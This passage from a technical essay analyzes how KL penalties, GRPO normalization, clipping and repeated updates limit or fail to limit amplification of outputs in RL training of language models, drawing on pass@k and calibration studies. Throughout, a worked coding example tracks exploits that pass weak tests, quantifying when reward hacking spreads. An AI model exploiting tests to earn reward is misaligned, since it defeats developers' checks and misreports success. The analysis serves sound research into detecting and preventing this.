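At 1/β = 5, the trained policy puts 97% of the probability on three sequences. The six other passing sequences get at most about 3% in total, compared with about 49% under the filtered model. When 1/β is 10 or more, nearly all the probability is on one sequence.

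Dymetman points out that the bigram family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. However, the policy that best covers the filtered model passes only about 39% of the time, so it is unsuitable when the goal is a high pass rate. In this family, a high pass rate requires giving up some diversity.

The limits of the bigram family do not explain the last step, from three sequences to one, because a bigram model can copy its first token twice and keep 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions. This policy always passes, as does one that always writes 000, but it has a smaller KL divergence from the reference, so the penalized objective ranks it higher at every β. Gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman reports similar behavior when the policy can represent the filtered model. Training from the reference at small β still collapsed, because the early updates that raised the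 pass rate also moved the policy towards a single answer. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

It is unclear how closely large language models resemble the bigram example. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model. Dymetman also says that researchers suspect the same even of a check for a particular word. But a large network can represent far more than a bigram model can, so it may come much closer to the optimum.

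### Small batches create gaps between tied outputs

Real training estimates the objective from a few samples per prompt. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, study what this does to correct answers. They group outputs into modes, each a way of solving the problem, and show that with unlimited samples the penalized optimum never lowers the probability of a correct mode. With a batch of G samples, the policy that maximizes the batch's own estimate gives mode i a weight of

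π₀(i) · exp(Nᵢ · Aᵢ/(β · G))

where Nᵢ is the number of times the mode appears in the batch and Aᵢ is its advantage, its reward relative to a baseline. A mode that does not appear keeps its old weight, and its probability falls if the total weight of all modes rises.

Suppose we update on a batch of eight samples from the coding task with β = 0.1, using the raw 0/1 reward as the advantage and treating honest passes as one mode and exploits as another. If one sample is an honest pass and the other seven fail, the weight on honest passes is multiplied by exp(1.25), or 3.5, and their odds against exploits rise from 9:1 to 31:1. If the single pass is an exploit instead, those odds fall to 2.6:1. About 7% of batches of eight contain an honest pass and no exploit, and 0.8% contain at least one exploit.

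Later in training, most samples pass. If all eight are honest, the batch's optimum favors the honest mode over the exploit by a factor of exp(10), the full cap of 22,026, even though their true rewards are equal. This is because an unsampled exploit counts as a failure in that batch. Subtracting the batch average removes the effect when every sample passes, but not when some fail. Fan and colleagues stress that one gradient step moves the policy only part of the way to the batch's optimum. Over many steps, though, a mode with an early lead appears in more batches and is reinforced more often.

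One demonstration uses a small classifier that sees a Persian cat and may answer either "Cat" or "Persian", both correct. Over 500 training steps, it always collapsed onto one of the two labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger batches delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with group-normalized advantages. Optimizers that accumulate past gradients generally made the collapse worse.

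The collapse also spread to inputs outside the training data. Training the classifier only on Persian cats made it worse at labeling Siamese cats, especially when the two breeds had more similar features. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. Inputs share parameters, so reinforcing an answer to one question also favors that answer on related questions. Larger batches made this spread worse, although they had slowed the collapse on the original input.

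### Remedies that also lift rare exploits

Several methods restore diversity by giving rare correct answers extra reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add β · log[π₀(z)/π₀(y)] to the reward of each passing output y, where z is the most likely passing output in the batch. At the optimum, this makes all passing outputs equally likely. In the task with the integers 1 and 2, many runs with this bonus produced both answers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, making probabilities proportional to reward. The paper argues that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

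Both bonuses treat a neglected honest solution and an exploit alike. If there is one honest program and one exploit, making them equally likely raises the exploit's share of passes from 10% to 50%. If there are 90 honest programs and one exploit, making all 91 equally likely lowers that share to about 1%. Equalizing also removes the limit of 1/p on how much a passing output's probability can grow. An exploit that starts at one in a billion would become as likely as the most common honest solution, if training ever sampled it.

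Fan and colleagues considered weighting responses by inverse probability but rejected it for language models, because the probabilities of long responses vary so widely that the updates become unstable. Their method gives more weight to passing responses on prompts where few samples pass. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the average share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points, and the average accuracy of single attempts by 1.4 to 1.6 points. The extra weight could be risky on coding tasks with weak tests, because exploits may make up most of the passing responses on the prompts where the fewest pass.

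### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to look for narrowing. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model's pass rate on a problem is p, its expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so when k is large, even problems that the model rarely solves can add substantially to the score.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks as k grew. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter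 base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. A model trained with another recipe started nearly 30 points ahead of its base but also eventually lost its lead. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for code and visual reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe this kind of training as often raising pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

With many attempts, a model can reach the right final number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, those with accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, a much harder competition set, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses do not seem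 to explain the base models' success, though these samples are small.

At the optimum given by the exponential formula, a binary reward raises the pass rate on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Pass@k then rises for every k, so the formula doesn't explain the crossing curves. Concentrating probability on fewer of a problem's correct answers can't lower pass@k on that problem either, because any correct answer counts. If the base model is ahead at large k, training must have lowered the pass rate on some problems. Suppose it raises one problem's pass rate from 50% to 95% and lowers another's from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, while average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%.

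Semantic coupling could cause such losses if training on one problem suppresses a method that another problem needs. The formula also gives no guarantee for benchmark problems outside the training set. The pass@k results are therefore evidence that trained models depart from the optimum, but they do not measure the size of the cap.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they examined makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can extend what it solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can also take a model beyond its base. Fan and colleagues think the two views are compatible, since training may search through abilities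 the model already has and still discard some of them if it concentrates probability too far.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@128 on that problem is 1.3%, so most tests would record a failure. The penalized optimum at β = 0.1 raises the pass rate to about 69%. The policy has only reweighted answers that the base model could already give, but the result looks like a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually solve a problem if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, and they base their argument on realistic values of k, between 128 and 1,024.

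Pass@k also counts whatever passes the check, including exploits. In the coding task at β = 0.1, the trained model scores 99.55% if exploits count as successes and 89.6% if they do not. A similar choice affects published evaluations of current models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differ greatly depending on whether cheating counts as success. These are evaluation scores, not training rewards, so the difference does not show whether OpenAI's training rewarded cheating.

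## What dividing by the standard deviation does to the cap

Within each group of G outputs, GRPO subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the normalized advantage, replaces the reward in the objective. The largest possible gap between two normalized advantages depends on the pass rate and the group size as well as the reward's range, so a reward between 0 and 1 does not have a cap of exp(1/β) under GRPO.

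### The normalized gap for a pass/fail reward

Let p be the pass rate of the policy that produces the samples. A 0/1 reward then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so in a large group the normalized advantages are

pass: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Subtracting one from the other gives the normalized gap:

gap = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, normalization in a large group at least doubles the raw gap, from 1 to 2 or more. It widens the gap most when either passes or failures are rare.

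| Pass rate | Normalized gap | Odds multiplier at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7.4 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 28 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 31.6 | 55 trillion |

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. In the coding task, the standard deviation is 0.0995, so a β of 1 behaves like a β of about 0.1.

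After normalization, all passing outputs have the same advantage, so the odds between honest passes and exploits stay at 9 to 1. The 1/p limit on amplification also still applies, because it depends only on passing outputs having equal advantages.

### How group size limits the gap

Real groups are small, and this puts a limit on the gap. Suppose one output in a group of G passes. The group's mean is 1/G and its standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The passing output gets an advantage of √(G − 1), each failure gets −1/√(G − 1), and the gap is

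G/√(G − 1)

For G = 16 with one success, the advantages are 3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure, a gap of 4.13. A group with one failure has the same gap, and every other mixed group has a smaller one. Reaching the gap of 10.05 from the large-group formula requires a group of at least 100. If the code computes the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, the gap for one success becomes √G, which is 4 for a group of 16.

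If all outputs in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. In the coding task, 85% of groups of 16 contain no pass, so they contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these groups silent and describes the dynamic sampling in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as a way to remove them.

### Outliers and tiny differences

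Normalization limits the effect of extreme rewards. If one of 16 outputs has a huge reward R and the others have 0, the standard deviation grows in proportion to R, so the advantage is 3.87 whatever R is. No set of rewards can give any output an advantage above √(G − 1). The gap between the best and worst outputs can be somewhat wider with graded rewards than with binary ones. It can be up to √(2G), or 5.66 for a group of 16, and reaches this maximum when one output is far above the rest and another is equally far below.

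LawrenceC's adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. In a group of 16, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.87 but shrinks the difference in advantage between ordinary sentences scoring 0 and 100 to 0.004. This limits the outlier's influence, but the group then provides almost no information about which ordinary sentences are better.

Normalization also magnifies small differences. If half the group scores 0.500 and the other half 0.501, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as in a group split evenly between 0 and 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, because the better output always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1.

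This matters for reward hacking because a tiny bonus can break ties between passing outputs. Suppose the coding reward includes a bonus of 0.001 for short code, and only the exploits earn it. With the raw reward and β = 0.1, the bonus would multiply an exploit's odds against honest work by 1.01. But if a group of 16 passing outputs contains 14 honest solutions and two exploits, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and normalization turns that difference into 3.02. If we treat the normalized advantages as the rewards, the same β gives an odds multiplier of about 10^13.

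A single failure in the group greatly reduces the effect of the bonus. With 13 honest passes, two exploits and one failure, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the bonus produces a gap of only 0.004. The bonus is therefore almost harmless while the model still fails often but becomes decisive once nearly everything passes, so testing the setup early in training would not reveal the problem.

Implementations add a small constant ε to prevent division by zero, and this constant also limits how far tiny differences can grow. In the group without failures, adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation reduces the gap from 3.02 to 2.3. Adding 0.00001 to the variance instead, before taking the square root, reduces it to 0.31. So both the value of ε and where the code adds it need to be checked.

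*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) analyzes image generators and finds that dividing by the standard deviation can greatly overestimate advantages. It suggests that adjusting the standard deviation term could reduce reward hacking.

The distortion can grow and then shrink as group size increases. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training settles when the reward includes a bonus for diverse answers. Normalization does not change the settling point with groups of two, but moves it from 0.875 to 0.686 with groups of four and from 0.792 to 0.713 with groups of eight. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695 with groups of four and 0.717 with groups of eight, close to the values calculated with normalization.

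### Repeating the update

The normalized gap depends on the current pass rate, so it changes as the model improves. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes this change for a binary reward. Each round computes the normalized advantages from the previous policy, then finds the policy that exactly maximizes the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the original reference policy. The analysis uses exact pass rates, as if groups were infinitely large, and omits the clipping that GRPO applies to probability ratios.

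The exponential formula applies in every round, with the normalized advantages as rewards. If p₀ is the reference pass rate and pₙ the pass rate after round n, then

logit(pₙ) = logit(p₀) + 1/(β · √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))

Every round starts from the same fixed reference, so the gaps from successive rounds do not add up, though they can if the reference moves. The added term is always positive, so every round ends above the reference pass rate. Mroueh proves that any fixed point, a pass rate that the next round leaves unchanged, is also above the reference pass rate.

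For the coding task, with β = 1 and ε = 0.00001 (the ε in Mroueh's plots), the starting logit is −4.60 and the first gap is 10.05. Their sum, 5.45, corresponds to a pass rate of 99.6%, compared with 2.7% for the raw reward at the same β. Exploits rise from 0.1% to just under 10%, but their share of passes stays the same.

Failures are now rare, so in the next round the standard deviation is small and the gap widens to 15.3. That reduces the failure rate to 0.002%, which widens the gap to 176. Soon p(1 − p) is negligible next to ε, and the gap stops growing at 1/√ε, or 316. In this model, the cap on the odds multiplier is therefore exp(1/(β√ε)), about 10^137 at β = 1. The cap now depends on ε, a constant added to avoid dividing by zero, instead of on the reward's range. If the code adds ε to the standard deviation instead of the variance, the largest possible gap is 1/ε, or 100,000 for the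 same ε.

The recursion does not always converge. Near a fixed point p*, Mroueh's condition for convergence is, when ε is negligible,

β > |2p* − 1|/(2√(p*(1 − p*)))

In one of Mroueh's examples, the pass rate starts at 0.1% with β = 5. It rises to 35% after the first round, falls to 0.15% after the second, and rises to 14% after the third. A low pass rate makes the gap wide, which leads to a high pass rate in the next round. That higher pass rate makes the gap narrow, and the strong penalty then pulls the policy back towards the reference.

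Small groups change these results a great deal. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive a formula that averages the advantages over all possible groups of a given size. The averages include groups in which every output fails, so the average gap is smaller than the gap within a group that contains one pass. Putting it into the first round at β = 1 gives:

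| Group size | Average normalized gap in the coding task | Pass rate after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 12.1% |
| 16 | 3.7 | 29.7% |
| 64 | 6.7 | 89.5% |
| Unlimited | 10.05 | 99.6% |

With groups of two, the pass rate is the same as for the raw 0/1 reward. With groups of 16, the average gap cannot exceed √15, or about 3.87, so no round can raise the pass rate above 33%. Over repeated rounds, the pass rate swings up and down and settles near 13%. The near-certain success in Mroueh's model at β = 1 therefore requires very large groups. At β = 0.1, the coding task ends with almost no failures even with groups of 16.

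Mroueh also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct on school mathematics problems with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. After one pass through the training data, its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely changed on those the model never solved at the start. This pattern resembles the recursion, but the average is far below the predicted values. For a question that starts at 21%, even the raw reward at β = 0.1 would give an optimum of 99.98%. The comparison is also inexact because the recursion describes only training prompts, and these results are for test questions.

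### The penalty in GRPO's own code

Mroueh assumes the exact KL penalty, but GRPO estimates the divergence from samples. Write ρ for π₀(y)/π(y), the reference probability of a sampled output divided by its current probability. GRPO penalizes each sample by

ρ − log ρ − 1

If the samples come from the current policy, the average of this quantity equals the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀). Its gradient is different because the algorithm treats the samples as fixed and differentiates only the expression above, which leaves out the policy's effect on which outputs appear. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages the log ratio over the reference policy instead of the trained one.

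The reverse divergence hardly penalizes making a rare behavior common. Suppose a behavior's probability rises from one in a billion to 50%. The usual divergence is 9.7 nats, because half of the new policy's outputs are about 500 million times as likely as before. The reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats, because almost everything the reference policy produces is still half as likely as before.

Vojnovic and Yun look for stationary policies, which the objective gives no reason to change when the old and new policies are the same. Every output y that such a policy can produce satisfies

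π(y) · (1 − A(y)/β) = π₀(y)

where A(y) is its average normalized advantage. Amplification is therefore 1/(1 − A(y)/β), which has no upper limit as A(y) approaches β. The exponential has disappeared, and so has the cap.

For a binary reward and very large groups, inserting the advantage of a passing output gives

β · (p − p₀) = √(p(1 − p))

where p is now the stationary pass rate. Because p₀ is not negative, βp must be at least √(p(1 − p)). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives β²p ≥ 1 − p, and so

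p ≥ 1/(1 + β²)

The starting pass rate does not appear in this bound. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library, the stationary pass rate is at least 99.8%. Here is the comparison with the raw reward and the usual KL penalty at β = 0.1:

| Starting pass rate | Raw reward, usual KL penalty | Normalized reward, GRPO's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.55% | 99.03% |
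| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% | 99.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 99.01% |

In the coding task at β = 1, the stationary pass rate is 51%, with 5.1% exploits. At β = 0.1, the pass rate is slightly lower than with the raw reward, because the reverse divergence penalizes nearly eliminating outputs that the reference produces often. But if the only way to pass is an exploit, that exploit could reach 99% under GRPO's estimator, however rare it was.

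Groups of two have a weaker bound. If one of two answers always gets the higher reward, its stationary probability is at least 1 − β, or 96% at β = 0.04. At β = 1 this bound is zero, but the exact stationary probability is the square root of the starting probability, so a 1% pass rate rises to 10%.

A stationary policy is a possible end point that training may not reach. A model can't learn from an output it never samples, so a behavior that starts with a probability of one in a billion will usually stay there. If the starting probability is exactly zero, it remains zero. Vojnovic and Yun also ignore clipping, which they justify for small steps.

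Vojnovic and Yun's analysis differs from Mroueh's in two assumptions. Mroueh uses the exact KL penalty and lets each round run to its optimum before recalculating the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun use GRPO's estimator of the penalty and look for a stationary policy, where the old and new policies coincide. Multiplying the estimator by π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that produced the samples, gives it the gradient of the usual KL divergence. The stationary policy is then the reference policy reweighted by exp(A(y)/β), as in the exponential formula, except that the advantage A depends on the policy.

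With this corrected penalty and large groups, the end point also depends on the size of the updates. Vojnovic and Yun's equation for the coding task at β = 1 has two solutions below 100%, at pass rates of 14.6% and 98.7%. If training starts at 1% and takes small steps, it stops at 14.6%, where the reward and penalty gradients balance. Between the two solutions, the penalty is stronger. Above 98.7%, failures are so rare that the normalized gap outweighs the penalty again, and the pass rate rises towards 100%. Mroueh's first round takes the pass rate past both solutions to 99.6%. For β below about 0.4, this task has no balance point, so training approaches 100% with either small steps or Mroueh's rounds.

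### Dividing by the mean or not dividing at all

The standard deviation is one of several possible divisors. Davis and Recht show that, with a binary reward, the average update for a prompt equals the gradient of its pass rate p times a weight, which is the average gap between the advantages of a pass and a failure. Using a given divisor therefore amounts to maximizing an increasing function of p whose slope is this weight.

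The table gives these functions for large groups and negligible ε, after subtracting the mean:

| Divide by | Gap | Function of p | Gap at p = 1%, 50%, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | p | 1, 1, 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 · arcsin √p | 10.1, 2, 10.1 |
| Mean | 1/p | log p | 100, 2, 1.01 |
| Variance | 1/(p(1 − p)) | log[p/(1 − p)] | 101, 4, 101 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. For a single prompt, they all increase with the pass rate, so a policy that always passes is best under each one. With many prompts, the choice of function affects how much each prompt influences training, but a sufficiently flexible model would still end up passing them all. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward, to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification.

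Their argument omits the KL penalty, which gives the functions different optima. In the coding task at β = 1, raising the pass rate from 1% to 100% increases the arcsine function by 2.94 but adds a penalty of 4.61 nats, so it isn't worthwhile. The best pass rate is 14.6%, which is where training with small steps stops. The optimum is 2.7% for the raw reward and 27.6% for the reward divided by the mean. At β = 0.1, dividing by the standard deviation drives failures almost to zero, while dividing by the mean gives a pass rate of 99.57%, close to the raw reward's 99.55%. Dividing by the mean widens the gap between the rewards for passing and failing when passes are rare, but the gap returns to 1 as the pass rate approaches 100%.

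*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends dividing by the mean because maximizing log p is the usual objective in supervised learning. With a finite group, the method maximizes an approximation to log p that improves as the group grows. For groups of G the average gap is

(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p

In the coding task with G = 16, this is 14.0 instead of 100. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of one success in a group of eight. Dividing by the mean assigns 7 to the success and −1 to each failure, while dividing by the standard deviation would assign 2.65 and −0.38.

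The difference is largest on the hardest prompts, where weak tests are most dangerous. If a task has no honest solution and 0.1% of outputs pass by exploiting the tests, the average gap with groups of 16 is 14.9 after dividing by the mean, 3.9 after dividing by the standard deviation, and 0.94 after only subtracting the mean.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports clear benefits from dividing by the mean when the checks are reliable. Its experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps with groups of 16. Dividing by the mean matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, and it improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect check to select correct answers, the models trained this way needed 2.3 to 19.2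 times fewer samples than GRPO's. The paper conjectures that GRPO loses pass@k partly because its weight rises again on very easy prompts, but leaves the detailed test to future work.

Two smaller studies found little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. The standard method reached 52.6%. Removing both the standard deviation and GRPO's length normalization gave 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. In early, uncontrolled runs, Yang reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The models in the 80-step study were still improving, so the choice may matter more in longer training.

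### Overconfident predictions

With a random reward, normalization can also change which output training favors. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true probability.

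Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains one prediction of 70% and one of 80%. The average raw rewards are −0.611 and −0.639, so 70% is the better prediction. Normalizing a group of two gives the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, regardless of the gap between them. The 80% prediction gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while the 70% prediction averages −0.4. The same calculation favors 90% over 80%, and so on up to the highest probability available.

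Larger groups have a similar bias. All predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the standard deviation of their rewards depends on that outcome. If the predictions are mostly above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event does not happen, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability assigned to the outcome approaches zero. Dividing by this larger standard deviation reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the bias in simulations with groups of 1,000.

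They tested this first on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With standard GRPO, the model always ended up predicting 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values allowed. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments and groups of four. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies:

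| Method | Synthetic data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO (subtracts the average of the other samples) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy at a 50% threshold was almost the same for all methods, about 75% on the synthetic data and 67% to 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiments, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same point in training as the other methods, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping earlier might have reduced GRPO's error.

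*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, also removes the standard deviation for the same reason, but its analysis finds that normalization does not always cause overconfidence. Normalization may sharpen the predicted distribution, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how the rewards vary under each outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to express its uncertainty in numbers. Removing the standard deviation raised the model's faithfulness score by an average of 0.06 across tasks.

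Removing the division by the standard deviation can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Across five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format an average of 76.33% of the time. Without the division, that average fell to 0%, below the untrained model's 4.74%, while average accuracy fell only from 30.18% to 29.26%. The paper attributes the failure to unstable training. Developers who remove the division to restore the raw reward's cap therefore need to check that the model still learns every part of a combined reward.

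## Repeated updates and a weak or missing reference penalty

The cap exp(Δ/β) applies to the optimum of an objective with a fixed reference policy and a positive β. Some training methods instead penalize each update for moving away from the previous update's policy, and others have no penalty. A bounded reward may still limit how far one update can go, but the changes add up over a training run.

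### How small updates add up

Suppose each update picks the policy that maximizes average reward minus c times the KL divergence from the current policy. This is a mirror-descent step, and the exponential formula applies to it with the current policy πₖ in place of the reference (∝ means "proportional to"):

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) · exp(r(y)/c)

Each update multiplies in another exponential, so the exponents add:

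πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/c)

After k updates, the policy is the same as the optimum with a fixed reference and β = c/k. Training for longer therefore has the same effect as lowering β. If the rewards change between updates, as normalized advantages do, the log odds between two outputs change by the sum of their k reward gaps, divided by c.

With a 0/1 reward and c = 10, each update adds 0.1 to the log odds of passing. In the coding task, raising the pass rate from 1% to 99% means raising the log odds by 9.19, which takes 92 updates. After 100 updates the pass rate is 99.55%, the same as with a fixed reference at β = 0.1, but here further updates would keep raising it.

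A bounded reward thus limits how fast the policy changes but not its end point. As k grows, the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on earning the highest possible reward. For a pass/fail reward this is the filtered model, so exploits level off at 10% of outputs. A flawed scorer that gave exploits 1 and everything else 0 would be more dangerous, because exploits would make up half of all outputs after 70 updates and 99% after 116, and would approach 100% with further updates.

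Small reward differences also matter more when the reference policy is updated during training. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.001 for short code hardly changes the odds of an exploit relative to an honest pass, however long training lasts. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the bonus adds 0.01 to the log odds each round, and exploits become as common as honest passes after 220 rounds.

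This drift can be hard to see in logs of the KL divergence between successive policies. Over the 92 updates that take the coding task to 99%, those divergences sum to about 0.05 nats, yet the final policy is 4.5 nats from the original. To measure how far a model has moved, developers need to compare it with the original model.

Adding a second penalty, for leaving the original model, restores the cap. Suppose each update maximizes average reward minus c times the KL divergence from the current policy and minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. Let xₖ be the total change so far in the log odds between two outputs whose reward gap is g. Setting the derivative to zero gives

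xₖ₊₁ = (c · xₖ + g)/(c + β)

This sequence rises towards the usual exponent, g/β, but never exceeds it. After k updates, it also can't exceed k · g/c, the total without the second penalty, so in a short run the number of updates can be a tighter limit than β. With c = 10 and β = 0.1, the coding task's pass rate reaches 80% after 92 updates and 99% after 253, and never exceeds 99.55%.

Some developers occasionally replace the reference policy with the current policy during training. Each reset allows another change of up to Δ/β in the log odds, so a run that uses N references has a cap of exp(NΔ/β). With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, two resets (N = 3) raise the cap from 22,026 to about 10^13. Readers can therefore calculate the cap from a published β only if the developers also report how often they reset the reference.

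### Clipping the probability ratio

PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping. For each sample, they compute w, the sample's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, a common setting, a sample with advantage A contributes the smaller of w · A and w′ · A to the objective, where w′ is w restricted to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The objective therefore stops increasing once w rises above 1.2 for a sample with positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with negative advantage.

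Like the mirror-descent penalty, this limit resets with each new policy. An output whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per update can go from 1% to 99% in 26 updates. That count ignores the lower limit on failures. If each update can cut the failure rate by at most 20%, the same increase takes 40 updates, because this limit slows progress once failures are in the minority.

Even within one update, the ratio can exceed the clipping limit. Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the ratio has passed the limit, but it doesn't bring the ratio back down. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and a large step can take a ratio past 1.2. If developers take only one step per batch, clipping never has an effect. Gradients from other samples can also keep raising the same output's probability through shared parameters, and outputs missing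 from the batch have no ratio to clip.

For language models, the usual algorithms clip each token's ratio separately, and a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Consider a 38-token exploit in which each token has a probability of 83.3%, so that the whole exploit has a probability of 0.1%. One update could in principle raise every token's probability by a factor of 1.2, which would take each token, and therefore the exploit, to about 100% without any token's ratio leaving the permitted range.

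### Training with no penalty

If β is zero and the gradient steps are small, the policy can become deterministic even though the reward is bounded. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a policy with a separate logit for each of K actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action is best, and the algorithm uses exact gradients. Each step changes an action's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, as in the earlier example of tied outputs. With a step size of 0.4, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

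The average reward's shortfall from the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If all K actions start out equally likely, the shortfall is at most 5K²/t, so with 10 actions it is at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps. Mei and colleagues also show that the shortfall cannot shrink faster, because for large t it is at least d²/(6t), where d is the gap between the best action's reward and the next best.

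The table illustrates this rate with the coding task, treating all passes as one action and all failures as another, and starting at a pass rate of 1%. It compares three kinds of update: mirror-descent updates that each add 0.1 to the log odds, gradient steps of size 0.4 on the raw 0/1 reward, and gradient steps of size 0.4 on advantages divided by the standard deviation, with very large groups. The counts of gradient steps are approximate.

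| Pass rate reached | Mirror-descent updates | Gradient steps, raw reward | Gradient steps, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 140 | 25 |
| 99% | 92 | 270 | 49 |
| 99.9% | 116 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 139 | 13,000 | 270 |

None of the three stops, but the raw gradient slows down because it is proportional to p(1 − p), so each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as long as the one before. For the same reason, it is slow to increase rare behaviors. An exploit that starts at one in a million and earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0 would need more than a million steps to reach half of all outputs, compared with 139 mirror-descent updates. This slowness can protect a model during a short training run, but it depends on the algorithm and the step size, and it doesn't limit the probability the exploit can eventually reach.

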